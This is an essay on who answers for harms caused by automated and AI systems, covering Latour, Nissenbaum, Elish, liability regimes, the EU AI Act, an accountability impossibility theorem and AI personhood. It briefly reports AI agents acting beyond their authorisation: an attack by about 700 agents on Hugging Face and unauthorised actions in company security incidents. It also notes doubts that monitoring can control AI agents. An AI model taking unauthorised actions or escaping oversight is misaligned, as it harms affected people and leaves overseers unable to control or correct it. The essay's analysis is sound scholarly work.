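Knowing who at Uber had removed the second operator would not settle who must answer for the death in Tempe. Latour treated the two questions as one in *Pandora's Hope*, where he concluded from his example of a person with a gun that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants". Companies and officials could easily misuse that sentence, since an office seems less responsible when it shares responsibility with a program, a written rule and a mistyped date.

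### From joint action to joint blame

Latour's premise is that the person and the gun produce the shooting together. To conclude that they share responsibility, he needs a further premise, for example that whatever makes a difference to an outcome must answer for it. An ordinary case counts against that further premise. Suppose a man claims housing benefit because his landlord raised the rent, and the benefit is later suspended. The landlord made a difference to the suspension, since without the increase there would have been no claim to suspend, but nobody would ask him to justify it.

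A more plausible premise is that someone must answer for an outcome if she contributed to it, could have acted otherwise for a reason, and had a duty to guard against outcomes of that kind. The manager who chose the threshold of 70 and the developers had a duty concerning fraud scores, but the landlord did not. The date, the written rule and a program that always gives the same form the same score cannot act for reasons. But this premise relies on a difference between people and things that observers who follow generalised symmetry are not supposed to assume. The critics who complained that the theory left out intention were right at least about using it to decide who must answer for an outcome.

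A defender can reply that Latour was only making a claim about explanation. We say that a late frost was responsible for a poor harvest without blaming the frost. On this reading, his sentence means that an explanation of the shooting is incomplete if it mentions only the gunman or only the gun. This fits his advice that an observer may name a prime mover as long as she includes the other actants, and Law's remark that treating people and objects alike is not an ethical position. This is the better reading, and it makes the sentence true. But an official cannot then use the sentence to excuse his office, because it is not a claim about who must answer for an outcome.

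### Many hands

People can avoid answering for an outcome without appealing to Latour's theory. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes this as the problem of "many hands", a term she took from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Her main case was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Earlier models had hardware locks to stop the beam from firing in a dangerous setting. The manufacturer replaced these with software, which contained errors. The programmers, the engineers who trusted the software, the managers who were slow to believe the first reports, and the operators who had got used to ignoring error messages all contributed, and each could blame the others.

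Nissenbaum added that people accept bugs as inevitable, that they blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum, 2022) argues that machine learning makes these barriers worse. Developers now build on other people's datasets, models and toolkits. They also expect a certain rate of error, so a mistake no longer looks like a bug. If the supplier advertises that the benefits program wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, the man's suspension is consistent with the program working as described, but somebody still decided that 5% was acceptable.

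When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find out who did what, but that does not mean nobody is responsible. In the Therac-25 case, investigators eventually worked out the causes. This would have been harder if the software had come from several companies.

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) argue that separate organisations, linked by flows of data, now often produce an algorithmic system together. The benefits office might rent its program from a supplier, which sends each form to a language model that it rents from a larger company. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along the chain. The office knows its supplier but may not know about the larger company. That company could update its model and change the man's score without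 knowing that he exists.

Actor-network theory is useful here because nobody in the chain has a map of it, and an observer who follows the links would draw one. The observer would also need to record who sets the terms, since a small supplier usually has to accept a large company's standard contract, which may make the supplier liable for errors.

### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

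One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. The operators, misled about how much water was in the reactor, reduced the emergency cooling. A presidential commission concluded that their actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training and the control room's design.

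Elish's other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, yet they had to take over when the instruments were least reliable.

The operators and pilots did contribute, and they had controls in front of them. To show that someone was a crumple zone, we have to compare the blame she received with what she and others could have known and done. Vasquez fits only partly, since she could have stopped the car. The caseworker fits better, since she has six minutes per file and an auditor who asks who suspended the man's payment will find her name in the log.

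A plain list of actants did not show who had control in Tempe. For Three Mile Island, such a list would include both the operators and the misleading light, but it would not explain why blaming the operators was unfair.

### Three rules for paying

In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the lawyers Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner try to turn actor-network theory into law. They sort cases by how people and machines act together and propose a different rule for each type.

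An algorithmic actant is a program that makes decisions on someone's behalf. Beckers and Teubner would hold the person or company that uses it vicariously liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work. If the benefits office let the program suspend claims by itself, the office would have to pay for wrongful decisions even if it had chosen and supervised the program carefully. The law would recognise the program as able to act for the office, but the program would not own assets or pay damages.

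In a hybrid, a person and a program interact so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. Perhaps the caseworker trusts high scores more on busy days, and the developers retrain the program on her decisions. Beckers and Teubner would treat the caseworker and the program as a collective enterprise and make the businesses behind it liable. The man would not have to prove whether the caseworker or the program made the mistake.

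In a crowd, many programs affect one another and nobody can trace the harm to any one of them. If hundreds of companies' pricing programs reacted to each other and drove up rents, a tenant could not identify a culprit. Beckers and Teubner propose compensating people in such cases from a fund financed by those who take part in the risky activity.

These rules supply the premise that Latour's argument lacked. Beckers and Teubner accept that programs take part in action, and then choose, for legal reasons, which people and companies must pay. But real systems are hard to classify. The benefits program is an actant if we say that the office delegated scoring to it, and part of a hybrid if we stress how the caseworker uses it. Lawyers would argue for whichever description shifted liability away from their clients. Researchers can move the boundary of the agent to compare results, but under these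 rules its position would determine who has to pay.

The American law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, puts more weight on control. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites its standard definition, in which an agent acts for a principal "and subject to the principal's control". He imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user chose the goal but may not have chosen any of the steps. Kolt doubts that monitoring, incentives and penalties, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work well on software that makes decisions people cannot interpret and acts at great speed and scale.

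If the user were liable only for the steps she controlled, she would do best to give a vague instruction and not watch what followed. Under the same rule, a company that kept an engineer ready to stop its agents would take on liability that a competitor could avoid by removing the stop button. Vicarious liability attaches to the decision to delegate, so it doesn't reward people for giving up control. Its drawback is that careful users pay damages as well as careless ones. Control is still the best guide to who could have prevented a harm, but a court should also ask who could have kept control and chose not to.

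### Providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role before anything goes wrong. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system in the course of its work. The supplier of the benefits program would be a provider and the office a deployer. If the program were high-risk and the office substantially modified it, the office would become its provider, even though it started as a deployer.

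A program that helps decide on public benefits would probably count as high-risk. Its provider would have to test it, document it and design it for human oversight. The office would have to assign that oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. A caseworker who cannot see why a score is high, and has six minutes to decide, hardly meets that description. If regulators enforced this duty, the office could not easily shift the blame for the program's failures onto her.

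These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as decisions on benefits, and the later one to AI in products already under EU safety law. Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the one the supplier might rent, have had separate duties since August 2025.

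The Act also leaves open who compensates the man. A revised EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it concerns injury, damaged property and lost data. A man who missed two months of housing benefit would have to rely on his country's administrative law.

### A theorem that nobody can answer for everything

The Act presupposes that some organisation can always bear responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, claim to prove that this fails for some groups of people and AI agents. (Their "horizon" is a threshold of autonomy and has nothing to do with how far a company can see along its supply chain.)

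They represent a group as a network of arrows, each showing that one member's output influences another member. The theorem applies only if some arrows form a loop that includes both a person and an AI agent. In one of their invented examples, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, a physician reviews the recommendation, and her corrections go back to the diagnostic program. The benefits office has no loop as long as scores only pass from the program to the caseworker. The developers would create one if they let the program learn from her clicks as she worked.

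Each AI agent has two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how much of the agent's behaviour comes from its own policy rather than from one its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how much of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs remains once we know the supervisor's beliefs. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two scores, so the diagnostic program, with 0.30 and 0.85, gets 0.255. They use Λ for the lowest product among the AI agents that are in loops.

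They then state four conditions for assigning responsibility:

- Attributability: a member bears responsibility only for outcomes that it affected.
- Foreseeability: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member bears more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The proof takes an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can affect. By attributability, only they can bear responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each has to predict at least one AI agent that is partly unpredictable. If the loop has n members, their shares therefore add up to at most n × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

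Λ > 1 − 1/n

Each member of a loop can bear a share of responsibility of up to 1 − Λ, so the shares in a loop of three can add up to the whole only if Λ is no more than about 0.667. In an invented group of traders and trading programs, Λ is 0.621 and the shares can reach 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough. If Λ rises to 0.7, they can reach only 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. Larger loops are thus easier to hold to account, the reverse of what Nissenbaum found, because each extra member can bear up to another 1 − Λ.

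The model assigns shares of responsibility to AI agents as well as people. Below the threshold, a "legitimate" arrangement for the hospital loop could give two-thirds of the responsibility to two programs. The model therefore starts from the inference we rejected in Latour, that whatever helps produce an outcome can bear responsibility for it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and every group fell on the side of the threshold that the theorem predicts. They note that this tests only whether the model is internally consistent. They also conclude that audits and transparency cannot help while autonomy stays above the threshold. This is partly true by definition, because a tool that let the supervisor see what a program believed would lower the program's epistemic autonomy.

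The contradiction depends mainly on the foreseeability condition. Non-vacuity plays no part in it, and weakening completeness only moves the threshold. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole had an effect. But they also assume that a member with no effect on an outcome cannot foresee it, so the foreseeability condition would still hold the responsibility of everyone outside the loop at zero. Dropping that condition instead removes the contradiction, because one member can then bear all the responsibility.

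There are good reasons to drop this condition. Suppose a caseworker, without using any program, rolls a die and suspends the man's claim if she gets a six. She could foresee the suspension with a probability of one in six, so under the condition she bears at most a sixth of the responsibility. If nobody else had any influence, the rest belongs to no one. Yet any complaints officer would hold her wholly responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1. They base this on a legal test of causation, which asks whether an act was a necessary part of some sufficient set of conditions and doesn't concern probabilities.

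The limit of 1 − Λ is doubtful too. If a program suspends 95 of every 100 claims for reasons that nobody can discover, the caseworker can still foresee a suspension with 95% confidence. An inequality in the paper's appendix accounts for how likely the outcome was to begin with, but the final limit doesn't. So the proof doesn't establish the threshold, but we still cannot both limit each person's responsibility to what she could foresee and insist that people always bear all of it. Courts often drop the foreseeability limit, for instance when they make an employer pay for a driver's crash.

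### Answering without dividing

The theorem also assumes that responsibility comes in shares of a fixed total. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reject this in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, writing that "Responsibility is not a pie". Two burglars who carry out a piano together are each guilty of the whole theft. Baum and colleagues likewise hold that the user of an AI agent and its provider can both be fully answerable for one harm. They think the usual problem will be that many parties are responsible and somebody has to put them in order.

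Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. She could not approve every message without losing the benefit of the agent. Baum and colleagues argue that she should instead set out in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which commitments matter and when it must consult her, then review the pattern of its actions and revise the instructions.

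If a student loses supervision, the leader owes him an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. She can justify what happened, or admit that the instructions had a gap and explain why she could not have known about it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener's earlier work, reply that the leader did have an opportunity beforehand, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. The provider must answer if the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions.

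On this account, the caseworker who rolled a die must explain herself in full, whatever the odds. In the benefits office, the manager sets the terms, so she would owe the man an explanation of the threshold and the six minutes. This puts responsibility much closer to control than relying on the log would. But it requires someone with time to inspect and authority to revise. An organisation could name an "overseer" who had neither, and so create another crumple zone. Baum and colleagues recognise that oversight can become mere show, and say organisations should put off using a system nobody can properly oversee.

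They also leave out groups of interacting AI agents and cases where several people share oversight, and the theorem is about both. Their point about shares still applies there, but it doesn't determine which of forty companies owes the first explanation, and an explanation doesn't determine who pays.

### Machines as actors in society

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose counting some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They count something as an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They exclude markets because a market emerges from what many participants do and issues no decisions traceable to it, whereas an AI system has boundaries and produces distinct outputs.

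Markets would count as actors under Latour's test, since they make a difference. The stricter test corresponds better to how a claimant experiences a fraud score, but it has awkward results. Whether the benefits program passes depends on how hard it is to override, so the manager could turn a tool into an actor by taking the "pay" button off the caseworkers' screens. And the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 look more like a market than one bounded system, although people had to respond to them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that their claim concerns how AI systems function in society and implies neither personhood nor moral agency, so a manager could not use it to pass her duties to the program.

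Giving a system a legal role of its own would be a larger step. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, from moral agency, which involves intentions. A company has legal agency, but philosophers dispute whether it has moral agency. Fourie thinks that an AI system might one day qualify for legal agency without being a moral agent, when nobody can adequately trace its behaviour to a human decision. Developers, owners and deployers would still be responsible too. He notes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent security incidents to a particular person or company. This does not show that nobody could be held responsible.

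The case for giving an AI agent a legal role is strongest when no owner can be found. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Under maritime law, courts have long been able to arrest a ship whose distant owner hides behind shell companies, and to sell it to pay the claim if the owner doesn't appear. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

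A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, so its owner has a reason to come forward when a court seizes it. Software is easy to copy, and a software agent's account may be empty by the time a court looks at it. A company that wanted to avoid paying could set up agents with very little money, as shipowners did with shell companies. The benefits program has a supplier, an office and a manager, and making it a legal person would give each of them something else to blame.
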